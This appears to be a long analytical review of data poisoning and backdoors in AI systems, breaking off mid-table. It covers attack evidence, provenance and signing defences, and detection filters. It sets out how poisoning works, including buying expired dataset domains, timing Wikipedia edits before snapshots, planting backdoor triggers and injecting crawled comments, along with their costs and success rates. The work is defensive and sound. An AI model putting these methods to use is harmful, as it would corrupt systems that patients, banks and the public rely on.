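Abtahi and colleagues conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health-care AI, typically with an attack success rate of at least 60%. They support this with a table of sample counts for six kinds of system. The studies they cite show that poisoning works on many kinds of model, but most did not test the systems in the table, and several do not support the counts.

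Besides Rando and Tramèr, the main sources are three attack studies. Wan, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned general language models on poisoned examples (*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, 2023). Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted backdoors in image classifiers (*BadNets*, 2017). Rathbun, Amato and Oprea attacked reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error (*SleeperNets*, 2024).

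| System in the table | Poisoned samples and success rate given | Source cited | What the source tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical language model | 250–500, 60–80% | Wan and colleagues | Sentiment and toxicity tasks, with 20–400 poisoned examples and nearly 100% success on larger models |
| Language model fine-tuned jointly by several institutions | 250, at least 60% | Wan and colleagues | Ordinary fine-tuning, with no federated learning |
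| Clinical decision support trained on human feedback | 100–250, 60–75% | Rando and Tramèr | A general chatbot, which needed about 2,100 poisoned examples |
| Medical imaging | 100–500, 70–95% | Gu and colleagues | Handwritten digits and traffic signs, with success reported at 10% poison for the digits |
| Scheduling agent | 150–300, 65–80% | Rathbun and colleagues | Six simulations, including driving, games and bitcoin trading, with 100% success |

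The sixth row, on vision transformers for medical images, cites a paper from 2018, two years before researchers introduced vision transformers. Abtahi and colleagues also point to ten supplementary references, so some of the numbers may come from those.

The difference matters most for human feedback. Rando and Tramèr found that 212 poisoned examples, 0.5% of the data, were enough to corrupt the reward model. The reward model's accuracy at preferring the safer answer fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But the chatbot trained with that reward model mostly stayed safe. For a backdoor to survive both stages of training and work on any harmful request, the attacker had to poison around 5% of the data. Less was enough if the model trained for longer or if the backdoor covered only one topic, such as murder.

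For imaging, the mismatch is in the attacker's access as well as the number of images. Gu and colleagues assumed that a customer had outsourced training or downloaded a finished model, so their attacker could change the training settings as well as the data. Ten per cent of the standard set of handwritten digits is about 6,000 images. In another of their tests, a backdoor made a detector read more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their results therefore support the vendor scenario much better than the image-archive scenario.

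The attacker in Rathbun and colleagues' experiments also had deep access and could rewrite an agent's recorded observations and rewards before each round of learning. The insiders Abtahi and colleagues describe have no access to the training infrastructure, so an employee who submits false feedback about an operating-room schedule would find it much harder to poison the system.

Some of the differences make the threat look larger. Wan and colleagues' success rate was higher than the one in the table, and their attack spread between tasks. They poisoned five of their ten training datasets, and the model then made errors on 13 tasks it had never trained on. However, they used only about 500 examples per training task, so 100 poisoned examples made up around 2% of the total. Souly and colleagues' work on language models is still the best evidence that a few hundred poisoned examples can be enough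 in a very large dataset. For medical images, that claim remains an extrapolation.

### What health-care workers think is feasible

Chang and colleagues' survey of 106 US health-care workers is a rough check on these scenarios. Respondents rated how feasible each kind of access would be, from 1 (nearly impossible) to 7 (very feasible).

| Possible attacker | Access or alter training data | Access the model directly |
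|---|---|---|
| Cybercriminal | 5.14 | 4.94 |
| Cloud provider | 4.92 | 4.69 |
| Health-care practitioner | 4.78 | 3.25 |
| Health-care organisation | 4.16 | 3.59 |
| Health-care researcher | 4.10 | 3.75 |
| Rival company | 3.56 | 3.52 |
| Patient | 2.19 | 1.96 |

Practitioners score well above the midpoint for data and well below it for the model, so respondents evidently weren't rating people on general trustworthiness. Abtahi and colleagues give their insiders the same kind of access, to the data rather than the model.

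The low score for patients is harder to reconcile with another of Abtahi and colleagues' scenarios. In it, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. Software turns the consultations into notes, and the health system later trains its models on those notes. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that recruiting the patients would cost between $20,000 and $200,000.

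Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the survey. Chang and colleagues asked what each type of person could do "on their own", and one patient with a false story can do very little. The respondents may also have been thinking of access to a database, which patients don't need if clinicians write down what they say. But the scenario would be harder to carry out than its price suggests, because hundreds of people would have to stick to a script and keep a secret for a year or more, and the attacker would have to guess how the hospital will select its training data. Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence as low and list no precedent. In an interview with the Swedish medical university Karolinska Institutet (2026), they called the scenario "hypothetical threat modelling, not a documented incident". A hospital would do better to deal with staff accounts and suppliers first.

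The survey also suggests that researchers focus on different systems from the ones health-care workers encounter. About 64% of respondents had used or encountered AI features in electronic health records, and 47% had met AI in administrative work such as scheduling and billing. Relatively few mentioned medical imaging. Yet of the 109 papers on the security and privacy of health-care AI that Chang and colleagues reviewed, about 36% concerned diagnosis from images, and only about 2% concerned predicting disease risk.

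Researchers may still have been right to focus on imaging. Nurses made up a quarter of the survey's respondents and doctors only an eighth, so it probably missed much of the imaging AI in use, and radiology accounts for most of the medical AI products that US regulators have cleared. But this focus has left record-keeping systems short of testing, even though their output can become training data for other models. The fake-patient scenario is worth studying despite its weaknesses because it is one of the few that start with record-keeping systems.

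### Finance, defence and public administration

The same approach works for a bank. Investigators who decide which transactions were fraudulent act as annotators, and the companies that supply fraud-detection software are vendors. The main difference is that some of the bank's customers are already trying to defraud it. Every transaction a fraudster makes may end up in the training data, so a patient fraudster could try to make a fraudulent pattern look routine before exploiting it.

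There is little public evidence about poisoning of working bank systems. In a laboratory test reported in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) switched 5% of the labels in a set of insurance claims between "fraudulent" and "legitimate". They trained a standard classifier on the altered data, and its accuracy fell by up to 22%. Ordinary monitoring should notice a fall of that size, so a real fraudster would rather get their own claims approved while leaving the model accurate for everyone else.

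Rathbun and colleagues' simulated bitcoin trader is closer to what such an attacker would want. It chose the attacker's action every time the trigger appeared and otherwise earned about as much as an unpoisoned agent. The team eventually lowered the poisoning rate to 0.0006%. A trading firm would need to worry about employees and suppliers who have access to the training process, since a customer could not carry out this attack.

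For defence and government, the open web is a more important route. In *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), Hershkovitz argues that an attacker may not need to breach a classified system, because leaving false material where a future system is likely to collect it may be enough. Hershkovitz wrote the study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, with support from the country's cyber directorate and defence ministry. Hershkovitz's list of possible attackers includes states, state-aligned groups, criminals, corporate competitors and insiders.

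Two of Hershkovitz's points apply especially to intelligence work. A backdoor can stay dormant until a crisis, so an adversary can plant it years before it is useful. Human review is also a weaker safeguard when analysts and models rely on the same sources. An analyst who checks a model's answer against Wikipedia learns little if the model got the answer from the same doctored article. It would be better to check against a source outside the model's data.

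### What has happened so far

The public record includes declared intentions to poison AI systems, cases where a system's answers were altered, and some cases where the model itself was changed. These are very different kinds of evidence, but news reports tend to call all of them poisoning.

Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, is evidence that some people intend to poison AI systems. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the campaign gives website owners links to faulty code, which they can hide in their pages for AI companies to collect. Its organisers say they want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Nobody has shown that it has damaged a model. The code is meant to lower a model's general quality, so clean data should dilute it, and companies can try to filter it out. An anonymous member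 told The Register that people at major US AI companies are involved. If that is true, it is more worrying than the links, because those people could have access that website owners lack.

Propaganda networks go further by placing material in sources that AI developers use. Hershkovitz describes how the Russian-linked Pravda network placed content in several language editions of Wikipedia, where developers may collect it for training or a model may retrieve it. This shows that the network could reach a source, but it doesn't establish what any particular model learned.

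In August, AdNews (2026) reported in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* that members of a Reddit group had posted a false story about Donald Trump dying of rabies, and that the AI summary in DuckDuckGo's search engine repeated it for a time. The posts were absurd, and one gave the vice president's age as 205. The episode shows that a group with no special access can get a false statement in front of users. AdNews says the language model absorbed the story, but the episode does not show that anyone altered a trained model, because AI search tools commonly summarise pages that they fetch when a user asks a question.

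The clearest case of users changing a live model is still Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. It learned from its conversations, and users quickly redirected its behaviour. The four main cases in Hershkovitz's study are Tay, the Pravda network, demonstrations that small changes to Wikipedia and a large image collection could reach training data, and a 2018 study on models for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. None involved a deployed clinical, financial or government model. Hershkovitz writes that poisoning "is no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", which is fair for the open web but goes beyond the evidence for those three domains.

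Two other reports come close to a sensitive domain. Chang and colleagues cite news coverage from March 2026 of researchers who used manipulative prompts to trick a bot that prescribes medication while it was running, without touching its training data. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an AI-generated entry, classifies attacks on language models in China as an incident that has caused or is causing harm. The harms it mentions, such as misinformation and misleading advice to consumers, are too general to confirm that anyone poisoned a particular government system.

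*Data poisoning*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, mentions a related supply chain attack. In May 2026, researchers found malware in the top trending model repository on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Malware attacks the computer that loads the file, whereas a backdoor changes the model's answers. But anyone who can get many developers to download malware could probably also get them to download a backdoored model, so the route in the vendor scenario is real.

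### Why silence is weak evidence

A poisoning attack becomes public only if someone notices that the model is misbehaving, works out that the cause was deliberate, and discloses it. If the chances of these steps were 20%, 50% and 20%, each attack would have a 2% chance of becoming public. These three probabilities are invented, but not unreasonable for an attack designed to look like ordinary error.

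If attacks are independent, the chance of hearing about none of them after n attacks is 0.98^n. After 10 attacks it is 82%, so an empty public record would be normal. After 150 it is about 5%. On these assumptions, an empty record is decent evidence that there haven't been hundreds of successful attacks, but it does almost nothing to rule out a few.

There are good reasons to think each step often fails. The health-care workers in Chang and colleagues' survey worried most often about models made inaccurate by poor data, and they would probably describe a poisoned model the same way. A hospital may fix the errors by retraining the model without learning what caused them. Vendors have little incentive to publicise an attack, and Abtahi and colleagues are still urging regulators to set up incident reporting for suspected manipulation of medical AI. Vectra AI checked analyst reports and surveys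 and found no figure for how often poisoning happens. The company sells security products, so it would presumably have used any figure it found.

The lack of public cases could also mean that few people have tried. Poisoning is slow, and an attacker often can't tell whether it has worked until the victim trains and deploys a model. Ransomware and stolen passwords pay sooner. Chang and colleagues similarly argue that the profit from attacking surgical AI may be small compared with the cost. Poisoning makes more sense for someone who wants a lasting, unnoticed bias, such as a state preparing for a future conflict or an insider who gains a little from each wrong decision. Those attacks are also the least likely to become public.

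## What can a record of where data came from prevent?

A provenance record lets a builder detect any change made to data after someone has signed it. It cannot stop a person with a valid key from signing poisoned data, and many plausible attackers in hospitals and banks are staff or suppliers who have valid keys. Even then, a good record makes the poisoned data easier to trace and remove. Records help least with text crawled from the open web, which usually has no trusted original.

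### From the scanner to the training run

At each of the 50 hospitals that jointly train a lung cancer model, software should compute a chest X-ray's hash as soon as the scanner produces the image, because a hash cannot reveal changes made before it was computed. When a radiologist labels the image "clear", the software should compute a second hash that covers the image and label together. Otherwise someone could change the label without affecting the hash.

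LAION-5B is a list of about five billion captioned web images. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that one version came with hashes of each image's address and caption but not of the image itself. Anyone who controlled an address could therefore swap the image without changing the hashes.

The radiologist then signs the combined hash. Signing tools usually sign this short code rather than the whole file, as *Sentry* (2025) describes for Sigstore, an open system for signing software.

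The signed hash goes into an append-only log. An administrator could still rewrite the log's database, so the log's operator regularly publishes a short code computed from all the entries so far, and the other hospitals keep copies of it. If someone later alters an old entry, recomputing the code from those entries will give a result that doesn't match the copies. The log needs to hold only hashes and signatures, so a hospital can delete an image for privacy reasons and keep its log entry.

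Before training, an engineer removes the patient's name and shrinks the image, which produces a new file with a new hash. Joint guidance from the NSA and partner agencies (NSA, 2025) recommends storing every lasting change of this kind as a new entry that documents the change. If the entry also identifies the earlier version and the program that made the change, another engineer can repeat the step and compare the results.

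The training software checks the records again when a run begins. If the database fails its certificate check, the NSA advises stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

Finally, the training team signs the finished model, together with a statement of which dataset version it used. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, calls this statement a provenance claim. It recommends signing once when training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. A buyer can check that neither the model nor the dataset has changed since signing, but has to take the team's word that it trained the model on that dataset.

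### Proving that one image belongs to a set of a million

The team can use a hash tree to identify the exact dataset version with a single code. Software hashes every image, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This last hash, called the root, is the code, and it changes if any image changes.

Suppose a dataset has four images, A, B, C and D, and the team has signed its root. To prove that C belongs to the dataset, the team supplies two hashes: the hash of D, and the hash of the pair A and B. A checker then works upwards:

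1. Hash image C.
2. Combine the result with the hash of D, and hash the pair.
3. Combine that result with the hash for A and B, and hash again.
4. Compare the final result with the signed root.

If they match, C was in the dataset. To pass off a different image, an attacker would have to find one that produces the same hash, which nobody knows how to do with a modern hash function such as SHA-256.

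Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of images the tree can hold. Twenty hashes are enough for 2^20 (1,048,576) images, which covers the hospitals' million X-rays. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 640 bytes, whereas a list of every image's hash would be 32 megabytes. With a billion images, the proof would need only 30 hashes.

The method also protects privacy. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a four-entry tree to let each party in a shared computation check the signed root without learning the others' inputs or outputs. A hospital could check that its X-rays reached the training set unaltered without seeing other hospitals' patient data.

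### What if an insider signs the poison?

An insider with permission to add X-rays can give all 250 poisoned images correct hashes and valid signatures. The images will pass all these checks, because a signature shows only who supplied an image.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends treating each signature as a claim by a particular person or organisation. The training team decides whose claims to accept, and it can stop trusting a signer whose claim turns out to be false. This doesn't prevent the first attack, but it makes the response much easier, especially if each person has a separate key.

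Suppose each hospital has 20 technicians who sign 1,000 images each, and one technician signed all 250 poisoned images. The table shows how much work an investigator still has to do after suspecting the right source.

| Who signs | Images under suspicion | Share poisoned | Random images to review for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000,000 | 0.025% | About 12,000 |
| Each hospital | 20,000 | 1.25% | 240 |
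| Each technician | 1,000 | 25% | 11 |

Personal keys don't much reduce the work of a blind search. Checking 11 images from each of the 1,000 technicians would still mean reviewing 11,000 images. But the record lets software compare the technicians using statistical checks for unusual labels or images, and reviewers can start with whoever stands out.

A record of where data came from also makes poisoned images easier to remove. The team can drop all 1,000 of the suspect's images and lose only 0.1% of its data. It doesn't have to work out which images are poisoned, which may be very hard if the labels look right.

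An insider can still frame a colleague by using their unlocked workstation, or spread poisoned data across several accounts. Stolen keys are a similar problem. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the SolarWinds attack, in which a leaked key let attackers sign malicious software, and notes that newer systems such as Sigstore use short-lived certificates. These limit how long a stolen key is useful, but they don't stop an insider from signing poisoned data with their own key.

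Tracing also fails if an honest person signs false data. In the hypothetical attack where paid patients describe false symptoms, the signatures would lead to clinicians who accurately recorded what they heard. Personal keys are still worth having, because most insiders would presumably be reluctant to sign false data that could be traced to them.

### What buyers can ask of suppliers

The NSA wrote its guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Much of it concerns data and models that organisations get from others. It advises them to use authoritative sources where possible, check a dataset before accepting it, and digitally sign it on arrival so that later tampering can be detected. It also advises them to track which data was used to train the models they build on.

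Buyers should also "strongly consider" requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's data or model is free from known compromised data. A supplier that has never looked for poisoned data can honestly sign such a certificate, because it covers only what is known. A certificate could still help a buyer hold a supplier responsible for hiding a problem. The NSA also suggests that suppliers should ideally describe their filtering methods and provide test results, which is more useful because the buyer can judge how hard the supplier looked.

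The NSA recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them, but Souly and colleagues' experiments later that year showed that this does little against a backdoor.

The guidance on public datasets focuses on two attacks that Carlini and colleagues described in 2023. An attacker can buy web addresses that a dataset points to, or edit a public website just before someone copies it.

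### Buying the addresses behind a dataset

Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, because distributing the images would be expensive and raise privacy and copyright problems. Each developer downloads the images separately. If the owner of a domain lets it lapse, anyone can buy it and serve different images to developers who download them later. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the developer see different content at the same address.

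The team checked the domains in ten datasets in May and August 2022, and priced them in July 2023. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 or 75,000 images respectively. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled a larger share, especially in older datasets with more expired domains. COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it was released in August 2022, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired by then. At its release, $1,000 would have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images.

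These shares are large enough to matter. In a simulation, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image in the way the attacker wanted 60% of the time. The team also searched two datasets for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

The curator can fix this by publishing a hash of each image as first collected. The download software then discards any image that doesn't match. This stops later swaps completely, but it also discards images that website owners have resized or re-encoded for ordinary reasons.

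Carlini and colleagues measured how much data a strict hash check would discard from Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so the check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but attackers can design images to fool it. Hospitals that exchange files directly can avoid most of this loss by logging each legitimate change.

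After the team contacted the maintainers, six datasets added hashes of their images, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Hashes also help only if people check them. Two older collections of face images had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection checked them.

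The datasets have changed since then. LAION-5B's developers withdrew it in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), the developers released a new version in August 2024 without the links to the detected material. The $60 and $1,000 figures that the NSA gave in 2025 are estimates from 2022 and 2023, and there appears to be no newer survey of domain prices. These estimates are good evidence that the attack was cheap then, but not of its cost today.

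### Editing Wikipedia just before the snapshot

Volunteers usually reverse vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but developers train models on published snapshots of the site. When Carlini and colleagues studied the English edition, its snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in a fixed order, so they could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when an article would be copied. An attacker could edit the article just before then, and the edit would stay in the snapshot even after a volunteer removed it from the live site.

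The team estimated how often this would work by combining its timing errors with the time editors took to reverse changes between January 2021 and June 2022. It concluded that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

The team calculated the 6.5% without making any edits, and left out limits on editing speed and bans on suspicious addresses. It expects those defences to prevent anyone from poisoning so large a share. The figure is more useful as the chance that a single well-timed edit gets into a snapshot, about one in fifteen. An attacker targeting one article on a particular drug could try again at the next snapshot.

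Copying articles in random order would make it much harder to predict when each one will be copied. Editors took an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism. If Wikipedia copied articles at random times over 24 hours, a malicious edit made at an arbitrary time would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time (1 − 2.5/24).

Another option is to delay release and apply corrections from trusted editors. Of the bad edits that editors eventually catch, they reverse about 50% within five minutes and about 90% within a day. A one-day delay would therefore cut the number of these edits that survive to a fifth. Neither method helps against an edit so subtle that no editor notices it.

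Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem before the study came out, but in May 2025 the NSA still described Wikipedia's snapshots as being taken at known times. Developers don't have to wait for Wikipedia to change the timing, because its edit history is public. They can check it for later corrections and drop any passage that editors removed soon after the snapshot.

### Text with no trusted original

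Most of the text used to train language models comes from general crawls of the web, where neither remedy works well. Developers have no curator-approved original of each page to check against, and pages change all the time for legitimate reasons.

Deliberately misleading text is already in these collections. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of three tools for trapping AI crawlers or feeding them bad data. They found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. One page had also reached FineWeb, a dataset prepared for training language models.

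The filters that developers use to clean such data may not remove it. Zhang and colleagues found errors in 66.5% of the code samples from Poison Fountain, the campaign that supplies faulty code to AI companies, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public set of filters for training code. Real code passed at a similar rate, 95.0%, so the filters were evidently measuring form rather than correctness. A trivial change in formatting raised the share of a crawler trap's output that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%. A record of each page's address would let a developer delete everything from an address once someone identified it as a source of poison, though the record alone would not have exposed the errors.

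Even that is difficult if the poison is scattered across ordinary websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much crawled text an attacker could reach through public comments:

- 3.4% of the 181,857 crawled pages they examined had a comment system.
- 71.9% of simulated comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text.
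- 5.5% of those then survived filtering.

Multiplying these gives 0.13% of all documents, about twice Wikipedia's share of one recent training collection. At that rate, an attacker would need to post on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, which automated posting makes feasible.

This is probably too pessimistic. Graf and colleagues didn't post anything on live websites, so their estimate doesn't account for moderators and spam filters. Their comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, while the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoor averaged 1,680 tokens. An attack through comments might need many more than 250 comments.

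A developer who has no original to compare against can check whether different sources agree. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, and the NSA repeats this advice. If the rule required ten sites, an attacker would have to plant about ten times as many copies.

The sites have to be independent, though. Ten sites that copy the same press release count as one source, and automated comments can easily fake agreement. The rule also excludes true information that few sites carry, such as a new drug warning that appears only on the regulator's page. Agreement is more useful in a hospital, where a biopsy or a later scan can confirm the label on an X-ray. An insider who can alter only the image archive would struggle to fake that evidence too.

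The NSA advises organisations that can't properly check web-crawled data not to use it for now. This is sensible for an organisation's own training data, but hard to follow completely. A hospital that fine-tunes someone else's language model is using a model that was almost certainly trained on crawled text, so it needs to know what data the developer used.

### Ingredient lists for models and media

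A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a product. Software companies already use these lists to find which of their programs contain a faulty component. A bill of materials for an AI system would also list the datasets and any earlier models that went into it. If a dataset later turned out to be poisoned, a bank could search its lists for every model that depended on it.

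In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum contents for a list of the datasets and models in an AI system. The list gives each dataset's hash and origin, how its creators collected and labelled the data, and any dataset it was derived from. It also gives each model's hash and the earlier models it was built on. The list's author signs it. The group warns that a list does not improve security by itself, and that organisations need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

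Many publishers don't yet document enough to fill in such a list. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated lists for 97,940 models on Hugging Face from the information their publishers had provided. The lists always had the required basic structure, but details such as a model's limitations and safety risks were often missing. Because the researchers made the lists themselves, the results show how well publishers document their models, not how many use bills of materials.

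Content credentials do a similar job for a single image, video or other media file by attaching signed information about its origin and any edits. A newspaper photograph's credentials might name the photographer and record how an editor cropped it. The NSA recommends using credentials to track training data, but notes that they cannot show whether the content is true. A developer also can't treat a missing credential as a sign of poisoning, because many genuine files have none.

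### Signed models, and who checks them

Public evidence of adoption is clearer for model signing. A model usually consists of several files, including its weights (the numbers learned in training) and its settings. The publisher signs a list of the files' hashes, and the user recomputes the hashes after downloading the files and compares them with the list. This protects against a compromised download site, but not against a publisher that signed a poisoned model.

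The chip company NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). OpenSSF has since worked with Google's Kaggle site on a prototype that signs models automatically when developers upload them.

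Checking the signatures on AI models has lagged behind signing them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto their servers, reports that enforcing signature checks at that stage is still manual. However, the software company Red Hat ships a tool that can automate it.

Experience with ordinary software suggests that model signing could take a long time to become common. Programmers have been able to sign code changes for more than a decade, yet *Claimed or Attested?* (Mockus, 2026) found signatures on only 17.59% of 5.87 billion recorded changes. Model signing may spread faster, because a few large websites distribute most models and could make signing automatic.

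A signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates, the text that software wraps around a user's message before the model reads it. Publishers often sign the weights but leave the templates unsigned so they can keep editing them. Signing the whole package and checking the signature whenever the model runs blocks the attack.

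Compressed models create another gap in provenance. Many people run a "quantized" model, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. A hospital might use one to keep patient records on its own machines. Often the original developer signs the full model and somebody else makes the compressed version. That person can sign the compressed version too, but their signature doesn't prove that they made it faithfully from the original.

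The obvious way to check a compressed model is to compress the original again and compare hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded enough about the software and settings for an outsider to repeat the compression exactly.

This problem looks fixable. In a trial on four of the collections, Liu and Tsai worked out the missing details and reproduced seven of eight files exactly. They also found one software setting that gave identical results on every type of computer they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Until publishers record these details, a hospital with the technical staff can check the signature on the full model and compress it itself.

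## Can poisoning be found before a model is deployed?

Builders can find some poisoning before deployment, but no existing check finds all of it. Filters for training data and scanners for finished models have caught most of the poison in tests with familiar attacks, but have done much worse against subtler ones. There is little evidence on how they would perform against an attacker who had studied them. One method has a mathematical guarantee, but it can make the model much less accurate.

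### How data filters work

Most filters for poisoned images start with a model trained on the suspect data. Software runs every training image through the model and records the activations, the numbers the network computes before producing its answer. The software then looks for images whose activations differ from those of other images with the same label.

Outlier removal is the simplest method. It averages the model's activations for all the chest X-rays labelled "clear" and discards the X-rays furthest from that average. This can catch a tumour that someone has labelled "clear", because it probably resembles other tumours more than it resembles healthy lungs. But it also discards genuine X-rays of unusual patients, which a medical model needs to learn from.

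Activation clustering splits the images under each label into two groups based on their activations and treats the smaller group as suspect. The idea is that a model recognises clean images by their content and poisoned ones by their trigger, so their activations differ even when the model gives them the same label. The method always produces two groups, even if every image is clean. To limit false alarms, engineers can ignore the smaller group when it contains more than a set share of the label's images.

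The spectral signature method finds the direction in which a label's activations vary most. Images that share a trigger tend to lie far out in the same direction. If a_i is the list of activations for image i, ā is the average for its label and v is the direction of greatest variation, then the image's score is:

s_i = ((a_i − ā) · v)²

The images with the highest scores are the most suspect.

### A test on chest X-rays

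Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, combined the last two methods into one score. Half of an image's score came from its spectral rank among images with the same label, and half from whether clustering had flagged it. Tamang tested this on 4,708 chest X-rays from PneumoniaMNIST, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The attack added a small white square to some images and changed their labels to a target class, which for the X-rays was "normal".

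The table gives averages over five training runs. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random poisoned image above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Poisoned share of all images | Poisoned share of the target label | Poison caught by clustering | Spectral AUROC | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 1.000 |
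| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 0.999 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.996 |
| Photographs | 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| Photographs | 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.963 |
| Photographs | 10% | 50% | 0.0% | 0.545 | 0.545 |

The backdoor worked at every poisoning rate tested. With about 47 poisoned X-rays, or 1% of the set, the trigger made the model classify pneumonia as normal 98.9% of the time. This is some direct evidence that a small number of images can backdoor a medical classifier, although the images and the dataset were tiny.

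Both detectors failed in the last row, probably because so much of the target class was poisoned. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images in each class, and 5,000 poisoned images were added to the target class, so half of it was poisoned. Tamang's clustering filter flagged nothing. It ignores any group larger than 35% of the images with the same label, which Tamang considers a plausible cause of the failure. Tamang has no explanation for why the spectral detector failed.

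The spectral formula suggests that poisoned images are easier to detect when they make up 10% of the data than when they make up half. If half the images are poisoned, the average lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups, so both are equally far from it and get similar scores. If only 10% are poisoned, the poisoned group stands out because it lies nine times as far from the average as the clean group.

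A hospital is more likely to have the opposite problem, with poisoned images too rare to form their own group. The lowest poisoning rate in the test was 1%, which is 40 times the 0.025% in the example of 250 poisoned images among a million X-rays. Splitting several hundred thousand "clear" X-rays into two groups would probably separate them by something more common than the poison, such as the make of the scanner.

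Clustering also raised some false alarms on clean data. It flagged none of the clean X-rays in any of the five runs, and none of the clean photographs in three. In the other two runs, it flagged 1,731 (3.46%) and 1,499 (3.00%) of the photographs. Those two runs differed from the rest only in their random starting point, and Tamang could not explain the result.

Combining spectral signatures with clustering clearly improved on spectral signatures alone, but Tamang did not establish that it improved on clustering alone. In the one run reported in detail, clustering alone caught all 235 poisoned X-rays with no false alarms, while flagging an image only when both methods agreed caught 145.

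### Comparing the data with a few known examples

A filter can do better if an investigator has already confirmed a few poisoned images. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used just 22 verified images from CIFAR-10, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. Their filter works in four steps:

1. Train a network on a separate set of photographs, so that images of the same kind get similar activations.
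2. Measure how similar each unverified training image is to each of the 22 verified ones.
3. Average the verified images' labels, counting "poisoned" as 1 and "clean" as 0, and giving much more weight to the most similar images.
4. Remove the training image if the average is at least 0.5.

The first tests used three attacks that leave every label correct and need no trigger. In each, the attacker makes faint changes to some training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen test image. Of the 50,000 training images, 500 were poisoned, and the filter found between 480 and 500 of them on average, depending on the attack. It removed between 769 and 995 images in total. Between 35% and 51% of those removed were clean, which was at most about 1% of all the clean images.

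After filtering, the attacks succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Without a defence, two of them had succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials, but the third, feature collision, had succeeded in only 15% to 35%, so stopping it is less impressive. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) had already found that the success of such attacks depends heavily on the test conditions. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51% when they added random flips and crops to the training images, which is standard practice. A filter's results are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the attack succeeded before filtering.

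Han and colleagues also tested four backdoors that leave labels correct, again with 500 poisoned images. In the three "Wicked" attacks, the attacker chooses the images that are most effective to poison. The table shows attack success rates after filtering. SPECTRE is a stronger version of the spectral method, and FLARE combines activations from all of a network's layers.

| Filter | Narcissus | Wicked-BadNets | Wicked-Blended | Wicked-SIG | Clean accuracy |
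|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 89.7% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 94.5–95.2% |
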